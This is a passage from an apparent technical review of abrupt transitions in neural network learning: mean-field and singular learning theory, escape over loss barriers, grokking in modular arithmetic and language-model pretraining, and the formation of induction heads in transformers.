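The cubic part of the target makes the switch abrupt. Since $r_3$ starts at about $-0.3$, the bracket grows with $m$, and a partly aligned neuron gains more from aligning further. If $r_3$ were zero, the benefit would level off as $m$ grew, and at fixed $r_1$ the minimum could move away from zero only gradually. With the cubic part, new minima form near $m=\pm1$, and they become as low as the one at zero when $u$ reaches about 30.2.

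Below that threshold, all the neurons fluctuate around zero. The fluctuations along $w_*$ grow as $u$ increases, so the network learns features, but smoothly. This phase connects continuously to the infinitely wide network with fixed features.

Just above the threshold, the network is in a mixed phase, where some neurons have aligned and others still fluctuate around zero. Each neuron that aligns reduces the error, which reduces the benefit of alignment for the rest. This feedback keeps the minima at nearly the same height over a range of $u$. Similarly, when a gas condenses at a fixed temperature, more and more of it turns to liquid while the pressure stays constant. At still larger $u$, only the aligned minima matter and every neuron specialises.

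The individual neurons therefore change abruptly, while the network's output changes continuously, with a kink where the first neurons align. Someone who measured only the loss could mistake the transition for a continuous one.

Rubin and colleagues tested the theory on 200 networks of various sizes. The smallest had $n=700$, $d=150$ and $P=3{,}000$, for which $u$ reaches 30.2 at $\sigma^2=0.18$. The networks began to learn the cubic part at about this noise level, and the change became sharper as $n$, $d$ and $P$ increased together at fixed $u$. The measured distribution of overlaps also approached the predicted one, including the rare aligned neurons. The measurements differed most from the theory near the transition, where finite size has the largest effect.

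The corresponding network with fixed features would need about 500,000 examples to learn the cubic part, compared with 3,000 here. Rubin and colleagues conjecture that a number of examples proportional to $d$, rather than $d^3$, is enough.

The self-consistent equations include both states at leading order, so finding the switch takes no correction terms in $1/d$.

### Modular addition

Rubin and colleagues also applied the theory to modular addition, where a network adds two whole numbers and gives the remainder after division by a prime $p$. Shifting the numbers leaves the structure of this task unchanged. This symmetry lets one write a neuron's weights as a sum of waves of different frequencies (Fourier modes) and treat each wave separately. If a wave has amplitude $A$, then schematically

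$$S(A)=A^2-gA^4+\gamma A^6,$$

where $g$ grows with less noise and shrinks as the network's error falls. The last term comes from an extra weight decay that Rubin and colleagues added to simplify the calculation.

The $A^2$ term does not depend on the data, so $A=0$ is always a local minimum and $A$ cannot move away from zero gradually. A second minimum, at $A=\gamma^{-1/4}$, becomes equally low when $g=2\sqrt\gamma$. The transition must therefore be first-order.

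For $p=401$ and a width of 1,000, the mixed phase begins when the noise $\sigma^2$ falls to about 0.227 and ends at about 0.175. The error stays flat before the mixed phase and falls by about 30% during it.

Dmitry and Lauren reasonably regard this as a major success for mean-field theory, because its equations directly produce the wave-based mechanism that researchers first found by taking trained networks apart. They also credit the theory with predicting the fraction of the data at which the network starts to generalise, but this calculation makes no such prediction, because it uses all $p^2$ pairs of numbers as training data and varies only the noise.

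### Where the equilibrium theory stops

The theory compares networks that have trained long enough to reach equilibrium with different noise, data or width. It does not include training time. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) describes competing minima that trade places when regularisation "or training time increases", but the part about training time goes beyond what Rubin and colleagues derived. Ordinary training also often stops long before equilibrium, and its noise comes from small batches of examples, so the noise varies by direction in parameter space.

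Averaging over all inputs also removes the gap between performance on training examples and on new ones, and that gap defines grokking. Rubin and colleagues acknowledge this, and report experiments on finite datasets in which the gap is present and neurons still align. The calculation explains how a network can switch abruptly from one set of features to another, but not why it would fit its training data long before it generalises.

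### Singular learning theory

Sumio Watanabe's singular learning theory describes competition between solutions in a much broader class of models. It also uses the Bayesian posterior, but the amount of data plays the role of system size. A solution can dominate the posterior either because it fits the data better or because more settings of the weights fit almost as well.

The learning coefficient $c$ measures the second advantage. As $\epsilon$ shrinks, the volume of nearby weights whose loss is within $\epsilon$ of the minimum falls roughly as $\epsilon^c$. *Math for AI safety* (2026) gives two simple examples. For a loss of $w^2$, the weights within $\epsilon$ form an interval of length $2\sqrt\epsilon$, so $c=\frac12$. An ordinary bowl-shaped minimum in $k$ dimensions has $c=k/2$. But for a loss of $a^2b^2$, the minimum is a cross formed by the lines $a=0$ and $b=0$, and $c$ is only $\frac12$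 even though there are two weights.

About 5.6% of the square where $a$ and $b$ lie between $-1$ and 1 has $a^2b^2$ below 0.0001, compared with 0.008% for the bowl $a^2+b^2$. Neural networks have many directions in which the weights can change without affecting the output, so their learning coefficients can be far below half the number of weights.

With $P$ examples, weights count as a good fit if their average loss is within about $1/P$ of the minimum. A solution with loss $\ell$ therefore has a posterior probability roughly proportional to $e^{-P\ell}\times P^{-c}$, and the most probable solution is the one with the smallest

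$$F\approx P\ell+c\ln P.$$

The loss term grows faster than the logarithm, so a simple solution with a small $c$ can be favored when data are scarce but replaced by a more accurate one as the amount of data grows.

Suppose the accurate solution has a loss 0.01 lower and a $c$ that is 10 higher. The two solutions are equally probable when $0.01P=10\ln P$, which gives $P\approx9{,}100$. At 5,000 examples, the simple solution is about $e^{35}$ times as probable as the accurate one, and at 15,000 the accurate one is about $e^{54}$ times as probable as the simple one. The posterior probability of the accurate solution rises from 10% to 90% over about 500 examples.

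Watanabe proved this formula for a fixed model as $P$ goes to infinity, under certain smoothness conditions. The terms left out include one that grows as $\ln\ln P$ and one that stays bounded but does not vanish. In the example, the switch would move by about 560 examples if the neglected terms differed by 5 between the two solutions. The two leading terms can predict a switch with useful but limited accuracy if one applies the formula to each solution separately. The formula describes only the solution that prevails in the end if one applies it to the whole model in the limit of infinite data.

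### Testing the formula and measuring the coefficient

Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023) tested such a switch in *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*, using a network that compresses six features into two numbers and then reconstructs them. Its solutions arrange the features' directions as regular polygons. A pentagon leaves out one feature and has $c=7$ and a loss of 0.069, while a hexagon includes all six and has $c=8.5$ and a loss of 0.048. The formula predicted a switch from pentagon to hexagon near 600 examples, and sampling from the posterior showed it between 600 and 700.

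They then trained the same network with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the usual training method, which uses small random batches of data. The loss plateaued at values matching the known polygons, and the estimated $c$ rose as the loss fell from one plateau to the next. But they never saw SGD switch from the pentagon to the hexagon.

For larger networks, nobody can calculate $c$ exactly, so researchers estimate it by running noisy gradient descent near the current weights. The less the loss rises on average, the smaller the estimate of $c$. Lakkapragada (2025), in *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions*, tested the method on linear networks for which $c$ is known and found the right dependence on the network's internal dimension, but with coefficients roughly 13% too low.

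In *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024) tracked the estimate while training a language model with about 3 million parameters. They divided training into stages at the points where $c$ stopped changing, then looked for changes in the model.

| Training steps | What the model learned |
|---|---|
| 0–900 | Which word fragments tend to follow each other |
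| 900–6,500 | Common longer sequences, using position in the text |
| 6,500–17,000 (two stages) | A circuit that continues repeated patterns |

They found no clear change in a fifth stage. Runs with other random starts divided into similar stages, and most of the stages were hard to see in the loss, so $c$ seems to carry information about training beyond what the loss shows.

However, the estimated $c$ fell between steps 6,500 and 8,500, whereas in the usual switch the loss falls and $c$ rises. The formula allows a solution with a smaller $c$ to win if its loss is no higher, but Hoogland and colleagues say that no theory yet accounts for such stages. Measuring $c$ during training is also a problem, because $c$ is defined at a minimum of the loss and a network in the middle of training is usually not at one.

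### Does gradient descent follow the Bayesian account?

The Bayesian theory describes how the posterior changes as the number of examples grows, whereas in training the weights change over time, often with a fixed dataset. Chen and colleagues propose that every abrupt transition in SGD has an underlying Bayesian transition, although some Bayesian transitions may not occur in SGD.

In *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet*, Murfet, an author of both studies, told Filan that nobody has rigorously justified the step from Bayesian learning to SGD. He cautioned that even the Bayesian prediction could fail in practice because "you can't understand every ingredient in an asymptotic expansion". *Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials* (2026) says there is little reason in advance to expect SGD to prefer solutions with small learning coefficients, but notes growing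 evidence that it does. *Math for AI safety* calls the question central and open.

Some of that evidence comes from outside supervised learning. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) studies agents trained by reward and finds that sudden improvements also coincide with rapid rises in the estimated $c$. Dmitry and Lauren similarly defend Bayesian theories by saying that Bayesian experiments often find the same structures as gradient-based training.

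These results support the view that both kinds of learning visit many of the same solutions. They are weaker evidence that the formula for $F$ determines when SGD moves between them. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, SGD never made the switch that they confirmed best in the posterior, possibly because a barrier lies between the two solutions.

### Crossing a barrier

A network in a true minimum has to pass through worse weights to reach a better solution. The loss never rises under gradient flow, so the network would stay there forever. With random noise, a series of unlucky steps can carry it over the barrier. *The global convergence time of stochastic gradient descent in non-convex landscapes* (2025) finds that the mean time to reach the best solution grows as

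$$\tau\sim\exp\Big(\frac{2B}{\eta v}\Big),$$

where $B$ is the height of the hardest barrier behind which a run can become trapped, $\eta$ is the learning rate and $v$ is the variance of the gradient noise. If the exponent is 5, the exponential is about 150. Halving the learning rate raises it to 22,000. A series in $\eta$ around gradient flow therefore misses the escape at every order, as with the decay of the hydrogen atom.

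Weight decay can create such barriers. In the linear networks of the previous section, an unlearned feature corresponds to a saddle. *Noise-Driven Escape from Metastable Phases explains Grokking in Deep Neural Networks* (Ersoy and Wiesner, 2026) studies three-layer linear networks with weight decay. Learning a feature of strength $\lambda$ lowers the loss by an amount proportional to $\lambda$, but it also raises the weight penalty by an amount proportional to $\lambda^{2/3}$, which is much larger when $\lambda$ is small. The saddle therefore becomes a minimum, and the network cannot leave it without noise.

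From a random start, their network learned both features within about 10 passes through the data. When they started it with only one feature learned, it stayed in that state for about 5,500 passes and then escaped abruptly. Across a tenfold range of learning rates, the logarithm of the escape time was nearly linear in $1/\eta$ ($R^2=0.991$), as the exponential law predicts.

The height of the barrier is less well understood. The fit gave 0.15, but the lowest path out of the minimum rises by only about 0.003. Ersoy and Wiesner attribute the fiftyfold difference to the network's many other directions, but using the lower value to predict the wait would have given a severe underestimate. Their experiment shows only that a barrier can cause a long delay, because they had to place the network in the minimum deliberately by first training it with stronger weight decay. Randomly started networks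 avoided it. They note that Zhang and colleagues looked for the kind of barrier that Rubin and colleagues proposed for grokking, found none, and suggested a slow, glass-like relaxation instead.

The exponential law depends on the noise staying roughly constant. In *Power-law escape rate of SGD*, Mori, Ziyin and colleagues (2021) point out that with a squared loss, the noise in SGD shrinks as the loss does. They find that the escape rate then depends on how much the logarithm of the loss rises from the minimum to the top of the barrier. Climbing from a loss of 0.01 to 0.02 is much harder than climbing from 1.00 to 1.01, although the loss rises by the same amount.

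Barriers also make the timing of a switch random. If a network has the same small chance of escaping at every step, 10% of runs escape within about a tenth of the mean time, and another 10% take more than 2.3 times the mean. The slow runs take at least 22 times as long as the fast ones, even if the runs differ only in their random seed. After the mean time, 37% of runs have not yet switched. Exact knowledge of the barrier and the noise would therefore give only the probability that a given run has switched by a given time.

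Real runs vary a great deal, but this does not prove that a barrier is responsible. Lakkapragada trained 500 networks on modular addition, and 168 of them generalised suddenly. The logarithm of the waiting time was only weakly related to the change in $F$, and in a second experiment the direction of the relation depended on how he detected the transitions. Neither experiment tests the exponential law directly, because the height of the barrier cannot be inferred from $F$ at the start and end of a switch. Varying the noise is a better test. A smaller learning rate or a larger batch should exponentially lengthen a wait behind a barrier but have a much weaker effect on a plateau near a saddle.

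## Grokking: generalisation long after the training data are fitted

Grokking differs from a plateau, where the training loss itself stays nearly flat before dropping. In grokking, the training loss falls early and only performance on unseen data improves late. A theory that predicts only the training loss would therefore miss this late improvement.

### The original experiments

Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), in *Grokking*, trained small transformers to fill in the missing entries of tables for operations such as addition and division modulo 97. The network received each number as an unrelated symbol, so it could learn how the numbers relate only from the entries it was given. In the best-known run, they trained the network on half of the division table. Its accuracy on that half was nearly perfect in under 1,000 steps. Accuracy on the other half hardly improved until step 100,000 and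 took close to a million steps to become nearly perfect.

The delay depends strongly on the amount of training data. Another task was to combine permutations of five objects, which gives a table of 14,400 entries. When the training set contained 25% to 30% of these entries, removing 1% of the data lengthened the median time to generalise by 40% to 50%. The time to fit the training data stayed between 1,000 and 10,000 steps. With much larger training sets, training and held-out accuracy rose almost together.

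With weight decay, the network needed less than half as much data to generalise as it did with most other changes to training. But the division run used no weight decay, which is a problem for any explanation of grokking that relies on weight decay.

### Late without being sudden

In the division run, the network began to generalise after about 100,000 steps and took up to 900,000 more to finish improving. This looks like a jump on a logarithmic time axis, but the improvement lasted longer than the delay before it. Grokking is always late, though how sudden it is varies.

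A model with fixed features can also generalise late. Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023), in *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, found grokking in linear regression and in Gaussian processes. Take a linear model with two weights, both wrong by 1 at the start. The training inputs have variance 1 in the first direction and only 0.001 in the second, while new inputs have variance 1 in both. Under gradient flow, the losses are

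$$\text{training: }\tfrac12\big(e^{-2t}+0.001\,e^{-0.002t}\big),\qquad \text{new inputs: }\tfrac12\big(e^{-2t}+e^{-0.002t}\big).$$

By time 5, the training loss has fallen by 99.9%, but the loss on new inputs has only halved, and it doesn't fall to 0.07 until about time 1,000. A network with a frozen kernel obeys the same kind of equations, so the leading term of the width expansion can already contain a long delay before generalisation.

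The choice of measure can make generalisation look more sudden. If an answer counts as correct once its error is below 0.1, the answer for the input $(0,1)$ switches from wrong to right at time 2,300, even though its error shrinks smoothly. This simple account does not cover grokking in modular arithmetic, where networks build new features.

### The algorithm for modular addition

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113, using 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. They then worked out from its weights how it calculates the answer. The network places each number on several circles. On circle $k$, the number $a$ sits at the angle $\omega_k a$, with $\omega_k=2\pi k/113$, and the network stores the sine and cosine of this angle. The middle of the network combines the two inputs through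 the identity

$$\cos\omega_k(a+b)=\cos\omega_ka\,\cos\omega_kb-\sin\omega_ka\,\sin\omega_kb$$

and the matching one for the sine. The output layer then gives each candidate answer $c$ a score that is approximately a weighted sum of $\cos\omega_k(a+b-c)$ over the circles. Taking the remainder needs no extra step, because adding 113 to a number moves it a whole number of times around each circle. The sums 150 and 37, for example, are at the same points.

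The network used five circles, with $k=14$, 35, 41, 42 and 52. A single circle would barely separate neighbouring answers, because the correct one would score 1 and the best wrong one 0.998. With equal weights on all five circles, the correct answer scores 5 and no wrong answer scores more than 2.6.

Removing these five frequencies from the network's outputs reduced its performance to chance, while removing the other 95% of frequencies slightly improved it. This is strong evidence that the network uses the algorithm. Other networks may not use exactly the same algorithm. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) cites findings that the number of frequencies depends on the architecture and that different training settings can produce different mechanisms.

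### Steady progress behind a flat test accuracy

Once they knew the algorithm, Nanda and colleagues could measure how much of it was present at earlier stages of training. The restricted loss is the loss when only the five key frequencies are kept in the output. The excluded loss is the training loss with those frequencies removed, and it is low only if the network can fit the training data by memorisation.

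| Passes through the data | What changed |
|---|---|
| 0–1,400 | Training loss and excluded loss fell as the network memorised |
| 1,400–9,400 | Excluded loss rose, restricted loss began to fall and the weights shrank, while training and test loss stayed flat |
| 9,400–14,000 | Test loss dropped suddenly and the weights shrank faster |

The trigonometric circuit therefore formed gradually, well before the test loss dropped. The sudden improvement came when weight decay removed what was left of the memorised solution. This suggests that a smooth theory could describe the internal change even if test accuracy appears to jump. However, both measures require knowing which frequencies the finished network uses, so researchers cannot use them to predict the drop in a new task. Nanda and colleagues also say they have no general way to predict when it will happen.

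### A late move from lazy to rich training

Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics*, argue that a network groks when it first fits its training data with its initial features and only later changes them. Their simplest example is a network of width $n$,

$$f(x)=\frac{s}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n\Big(w_i\cdot x+\frac b2\,(w_i\cdot x)^2\Big),$$

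with a target that is the square of the input's component along one unknown direction. With frozen features, it needs on the order of $d^2$ examples. A network that can turn its weights towards the unknown direction may need only about $d$. Between these two amounts, the early solution fits the training data but does badly on new inputs, and a better solution is available later.

The output scale $s$ controls how lazy training is, and a small $b$ makes the initial features less suitable for the task. Kumar and colleagues reduced the learning rate in proportion to $1/s^2$ so that early training ran at the same speed for every $s$. Increasing $s$ lengthened the delay before generalisation, and decreasing it made grokking disappear. Changing the output scale also eliminated grokking in the transformer that Nanda and colleagues had studied and in a network trained on handwritten digits.

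These experiments show that laziness can control the delay. They also show that weight decay is not always the cause of grokking, because the simple network grokked under plain gradient descent without it, and its weights grew. The theory does not predict exactly how long the delay will be or how much data grokking requires.

An expansion in $1/s$ around the lazy limit adds small corrections to the poor kernel solution, so it does not show the later improvement when $s$ is large. The truncated width expansion has the same problem, and its inaccuracies build up during the delay, as on a plateau, because small training errors remain. The mean-field limit is a better starting point because, in this example, the loss on new inputs depends only on the average of the $w_i$ and the average of their products, which both remain well defined at infinite width. The delay should therefore appear in the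 leading term.

### A kernel solution with a limited lifetime

Large starting weights are another way to make training lazy. Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, linked grokking to the size of the weights and induced it in networks trained on images, language and molecules. Lyu, Jin and colleagues (2023), in *Dichotomy of Early and Late Phase Implicit Biases Can Provably Induce Grokking*, proved a version of this link. Their networks start with weights of size $\alpha$, much larger than usual, and train by gradient flow with a small weight decay $\mu$.

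Early in training, the weights keep almost the same direction and shrink as $\alpha e^{-\mu t}$. While they are large, a slight change of direction is enough to fit the data, so the network behaves like one with a frozen kernel. This ends when $\alpha e^{-\mu t}$ reaches order 1, at

$$t\approx\frac{\ln\alpha}{\mu}.$$

For $\alpha=1{,}000$ and $\mu=0.01$, the wait of $\ln\alpha/\mu$ is about 690 time units. Doubling $\alpha$ adds about 69 units, while halving $\mu$ doubles the wait. The theorem holds for smooth networks whose output is zero at the start and scales as a fixed power of the weights. For any small fraction $c$, the network still has the kernel solution at $(1-c)\ln\alpha/\mu$. By $(1+c)\ln\alpha/\mu$ it has come close to satisfying the conditions for a solution with the smallest possible weights, provided $\alpha$ is large enough. The transition is therefore short relative to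 the wait, but it may still take many time units.

One of Lyu and colleagues' examples is simple enough to solve by hand. The model is $f(x)=\sum_k(u_k^2-v_k^2)\,x_k$, and all the weights start at $\alpha$. Each product $u_kv_k$ equals $\beta=\alpha^2e^{-2\mu t}$ whatever the data. With a single training example, the effective weights are

$$u_k^2-v_k^2=2\beta\sinh(mx_k),$$

where $m$ takes whatever value makes the output match the target. Suppose the correct rule is $f(x)=x_1$ and the training example is $x=(1,\,0.5)$ with target 1. When $\beta$ is large, the hyperbolic sine is nearly linear and the effective weights are $(0.8,\,0.4)$, which fits the example but is the wrong rule. When $\beta$ is small, the larger input receives almost all the weight, and the model approaches the correct rule. The table uses $\alpha=1{,}000$ and $\mu=0.01$ and ignores the slight training error that weight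 decay causes.

| Time | Effective weights | Mean squared error on new inputs |
|---|---|---|
| 600 | 0.80, 0.40 | 0.200 |
| 691 | 0.80, 0.39 | 0.194 |
| 800 | 0.86, 0.27 | 0.094 |
| 900 | 0.94, 0.12 | 0.017 |
| 1,000 | 0.98, 0.04 | 0.003 |

The model fits its training example almost immediately. Its improvement on new inputs begins near the predicted time and takes about another 200 time units. An expansion around the kernel solution in powers of $1/\beta^2$ converges only until about time 740, before most of the improvement has occurred. Shifting the time variable fixes this, as it does for the logistic equation. If $\tau=t-\ln\alpha/\mu$, then $\beta=e^{-2\mu\tau}$, and $\alpha$ disappears from the solution. The leading term then describes the whole transition.

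The same reasoning applies to the width $n$. A two-layer ReLU network in the standard scaling computes the same function as a mean-field network whose weights are $n^{1/4}$ times larger. The kernel stage should therefore last about $\ln n/(4\mu)$ if weight decay is weak enough for the network to keep fitting its data. A series in $1/n$ at a fixed time would describe only this stage, but an expansion in which the time grows with $\ln n$ could include the transition. Nobody seems to have done this calculation for a general network.

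Lyu and colleagues tested the theory by training a network on 5% of the entries in a multiplication table for the numbers 0 to 96. The network fitted these entries in about 10 steps, but its error on the others fell only after about a million. With $\alpha=10$, $\mu=0.0001$ and a learning rate of 0.1, the formula gives 230,000 steps, which is too low by a factor of about four. This discrepancy is not surprising when $\alpha$ is only 10.

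The late solution can be worse than the early one. Lyu and colleagues also constructed a task that suited the kernel solution, and accuracy on new data fell from 100% to nearly 50% late in training, which they call "misgrokking". This drop supports their account, because a general tendency for longer training to improve a network would not produce it.

In *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking*, Boursier and colleagues (2025) describe a similar two-stage process for a broad class of losses. Gradient flow first fits the data, and then weight decay slowly reduces the weights over a time of order $1/\mu$. An expansion in $\mu$ captures the second stage if $\mu t$ is held fixed, but misses it if $t$ is held fixed. However, the results of Kumar and colleagues show that grokking does not require shrinking weights, and *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) still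 describes the causal role of weight size as unclear.

### A slower but more efficient circuit

*Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (Varma, Shah and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2023) attributes the late improvement to competition between a memorising circuit and a generalising one. The paper calls a circuit efficient if it produces confident outputs with small weights. The generalising circuit forms more slowly than the memorising circuit but is more efficient, so weight decay gradually shifts weight towards it. In the paper's toy model, each circuit's strength is the product of two weights, and the generalising circuit starts with smaller ones. The same structure produces a plateau near a saddle. Accuracy on a new input changes suddenly when the generalising circuit's score overtakes the memorising circuit's, even if both strengths change gradually.

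A memorising circuit has to store every new example, so it becomes less efficient as the dataset grows, while a generalising circuit does not. There should therefore be a critical number of examples at which the two are equally efficient. Varma and colleagues derived several predictions from this and tested them on addition modulo 113:

- Networks trained on random labels needed larger weights to produce the same outputs as the dataset grew. Generalising networks did not.
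- When a network that had already generalised continued training on a small enough part of its data, its test accuracy collapsed. The dataset size at which this happened did not depend on the strength of weight decay.
- Near the critical size, some networks should settle on a mixture of circuits with intermediate accuracy. At least 6 of 200 runs clearly did.

The second result is the most convincing, because the theory predicted both the collapse and its independence from weight decay before anyone reported either. The third is weaker, because the theory allowed such mixtures but did not require them. Varma and colleagues acknowledge that their account does not fully explain grokking without weight decay, and they do not explain why the generalising circuit forms more slowly.

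As with the two competing states discussed earlier, a series around the memorising circuit alone would not contain the generalising one. Including both circuits in the description makes it possible to compare them and find the critical size. The delay before generalisation depends on how small the generalising circuit is at the start, so an expansion in that starting size has to consider times that increase with the delay.

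### Does grokking need large steps or great depth?

Lyu and colleagues prove their result under gradient flow, so at least one form of grokking occurs without any corrections in the learning rate $\eta$. Such corrections might change the length of the delay, but they do not cause it. Some researchers attribute grokking instead to "slingshots", instabilities that make the loss spike suddenly under optimisers that adapt their step sizes. A series around $\eta=0$ is unlikely to capture slingshots, or grokking that depends on them, for the same reason that it fails at the edge of stability.

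Grokking doesn't require depth either, because networks with one hidden layer grok. When $L/n$ is small, the first correction to the kernel is too small to turn a poor solution into a good one.

### Slow relaxation, as in a glass

If molten glass cools quickly, its molecules get stuck in a disordered arrangement and then rearrange very slowly. In *Is Grokking a Computational Glass Relaxation?*, Zhang, Shang and colleagues (2025) compare memorisation to the rapid cooling and later generalisation to the slow rearrangement, with training loss in the role of energy. They estimated how many settings of the weights give each combination of training loss and test accuracy, and found that generalising solutions were more numerous. A long search is therefore enough to delay generalisation, even without a barrier.

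*Is Grokking a Computational Glass Relaxation?* also describes an optimiser, WanD, that removes the delay before generalisation and finds generalising solutions with large weights. This is a good counterexample to the idea that weight size alone determines whether a network generalises. It is weaker evidence that grokking is a glass relaxation, since other accounts also allow a different optimiser to shorten the delay.

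The number of solutions does not determine how long training takes to reach one. An expansion around equilibrium, in inverse width or inverse input dimension, would describe the final state but not the slow approach to it. To capture a glass-like delay, a theory would have to follow the training dynamics over a time that grows with the delay.

### Is there a phase transition?

In Rubin and colleagues' theory, networks at equilibrium switch abruptly between two solutions. This raises the testable question of whether the change becomes sharper without limit as the system grows. In *Grokking as a Falsifiable Finite-Size Transition*, Bi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used the prime $p$ in modular addition as the system's size. They varied the fraction of pairs in the training set and kept the transformer's width fixed at 128, along with the rest of its design. Their order parameter compares the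 variance of the network's internal activity in its five strongest directions with the variance in all the others. It grows when the activity concentrates in a few patterns, as it does in the trigonometric algorithm.

The first experiment covered 13 primes from 53 to 251 and ten training fractions, with 50 random starts for each combination, which gave 6,500 networks for addition. A second experiment used six primes from 149 to 397 and training fractions between 0.36 and 0.46. Bi and colleagues applied three tests.

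The first test was whether curves for different primes cross at the same training fraction. They used a ratio of averages of the order parameter $m$ over random starts,

$$U=1-\frac{\langle m^4\rangle}{3\langle m^2\rangle^2},$$

which should be independent of size at a phase transition. The curves crossed near a fraction of 0.39 in the first experiment and 0.418 in the second, with less scatter in the second.

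In a smooth crossover, the peak of the variation in $m$ between random starts should eventually stop growing with $p$. A power law fitted the peaks better than a curve that levels off, by 11.4 and then 16.8 on the Akaike information criterion, a standard score for comparing models. A difference of 16.8 is large, but it rests on the peaks for only six primes. It counts against the one levelling-off curve tested but does not rule out every smooth alternative.

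The third test, on whether the transition is first-order, gave conflicting results. At the largest primes, $U$ became strongly negative, which can indicate two competing states, but the distribution of $m$ had one peak instead of two. Bi and colleagues leave the question open.

Another limitation is that training stopped after at most 40,000 steps. Power and colleagues found that the time to generalise rises steeply as the training fraction falls, so a fixed step limit can create a boundary by itself. Varma and colleagues put the critical size for addition modulo 113 below 1,500 pairs, or 12% of the total, far from the 39% to 42% found here. The networks differ, so the figures need not agree, but the gap suggests that the boundary may partly reflect the step limit. Repeating the experiment with a much longer limit would test this. Increasing the width along with $p$ would also help, because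 $p$ rises from 0.4 to 3 times the width across the two experiments.

*Grokking as Dimensional Phase Transition in Neural Networks* (Wang, 2026) makes a stronger claim on less relevant evidence. Wang lets large gradient values spill over to neighbouring weights on an artificial graph and measures how far each cascade spreads. The largest cascade grows with the number of weights $N$ as $N^D$, and $D$ rises from 0.90 before the network learns to 1.20 afterwards. From the smallest network (81 weights) to the largest (2,001), the largest cascade therefore grows 18-fold before learning and 47-fold after it.

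In this study, Wang trains and evaluates a small network on all four possible XOR inputs, so training and evaluation accuracy rise together and there is no delayed generalisation. The experiment shows that gradients change when the network learns abruptly. The claim about grokking depends on a companion study Wang refers to, on modular addition with separate test data.

### Grokking in language-model pretraining

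Language models usually see most of their training text only once, so they don't spend a long period repeating examples they have already memorised. Researchers therefore have to redefine grokking to look for it in these models. Li, Fan and Zhou (2025), in *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, examined ten checkpoints of OLMoE, a 7-billion-parameter model. They counted a training text as memorised once its loss fell to a low level and stayed there, and measured generalisation by accuracy on mathematics, programming and question-answering benchmarks.

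Different groups of texts reached a low loss at different times, and performance on related questions improved later. The lag was longer for groups that the model took longer to memorise. This differs from the pattern in the small tasks, where the model fits most of the training data and later improves on most test questions at once. Even after the loss on the texts had stopped falling, the model routed them through its internal components in increasingly similar ways.

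The changes in routing are interesting, but the evidence for sudden generalisation is weak. Li and colleagues grouped test questions by the checkpoint at which the model began to get them consistently right, so each group's accuracy must rise around that checkpoint even if overall accuracy improves smoothly. They paired each group with training texts with similar content, so the length of the lag depends partly on how they were matched. A model can also have a low loss on a text it has not yet seen, which would count as generalisation in the original experiments.

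*A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models* (2026) stays closer to the original definition of grokking. It follows models with 35, 60 and 130 million parameters on five grammatical phenomena, and builds substitute training and validation sets based on the models' exposure to relevant training text. Accuracy consistently became high on the substitute training set before it did on the substitute validation set. This is good evidence of delayed generalisation in small language models, but it does not show that the later improvement is a phase transition, or that large models learn most of their abilities this way.

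## Sudden formation of circuits in transformers

The circuit for modular addition took thousands of passes through the data to form. A simpler circuit forms much faster, early in the training of language models, and lets them continue a pattern they have seen only once. Theorists can now calculate how long this circuit takes to appear in simplified transformers.

### Attention and the induction head

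A transformer represents each token (a word or piece of a word) as a list of numbers, and attention moves information between positions in the text. In an attention head, position $i$ takes a weighted average over itself and all earlier positions $j$, with weights

$$A_{ij}=\frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{k\le i}e^{s_{ik}}},\qquad s_{ij}=(W_Qx_i)\cdot(W_Kx_j).$$

Here $x_i$ is the list at position $i$, and $W_Q$ and $W_K$ are trained matrices called the query and the key. This formula, called the softmax, makes the weights positive and add up to 1. A third matrix, the value, determines what the head copies from each position. Before training, the scores $s_{ij}$ are typically close to zero, so a head averages almost evenly over the text so far.

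Suppose a text mentions Ada Lovelace, and later the token "Ada" appears again. Predicting "Lovelace" takes two attention heads in different layers. The first adds a record of the previous token to each position, so the position of "Lovelace" records that "Ada" came before it. The second, called the induction head, attends mostly to positions whose record matches the current token and raises the probability of the tokens at those positions. This mechanism works for any pair of tokens, even one that never occurred in training.

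Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, followed 34 transformers through training. They measured in-context learning, the ability to use earlier text, by comparing a model's loss on the 500th token of a text with its loss on the 50th. In models of every size with more than one layer, most of this ability appeared in a short window early in training. Induction heads formed in the same window, and the loss curve had a bump there. Changing the architecture to shift when the heads could form also shifted the jump in in-context learning. Disabling the heads in small trained models removed much of the ability. For large models, the evidence was mainly correlational.

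### Intervening during training

Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024), in *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, separated the parts of the circuit in a two-layer transformer. Each training sequence showed two handwritten characters with labels, then one of the characters again, and the model had to give its label. The labels changed at random between sequences, so memorising them was useless. There were five possible labels, but the model soon reached 50% accuracy by splitting its probability between the two in the sequence. Accuracy stayed there for a while, then rose abruptly to 99.99% as induction heads formed.

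The researchers then used a method they call clamping, which holds chosen activations at set values throughout training so that one part of a circuit can develop independently of another. They identified three parts that each develop smoothly, and proposed that their interaction produces the apparent jump. One of the three copies the label to the output, a step earlier work often assumed to be easy.

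The model also formed more induction heads than it needed. Disabling the strongest of the second layer's eight heads after training reduced accuracy by only about 1%. A model trained with only one of the eight active still learned the task, whichever head it was, but the jump came later.

### Inside the plateau

In *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?*, Gopalani and Hu (2025) looked for patterns common to many tasks. Their main task gives the model 16 numbers and asks for the first number, followed by the sum of each neighbouring pair modulo 17. For an input beginning 3, 5, 16, the answer begins 3, 8, 4. The model had one layer and one head, and used linear attention, which leaves out the softmax. Every training step used 256 new sequences, so the model was not memorising examples and this was not grokking.

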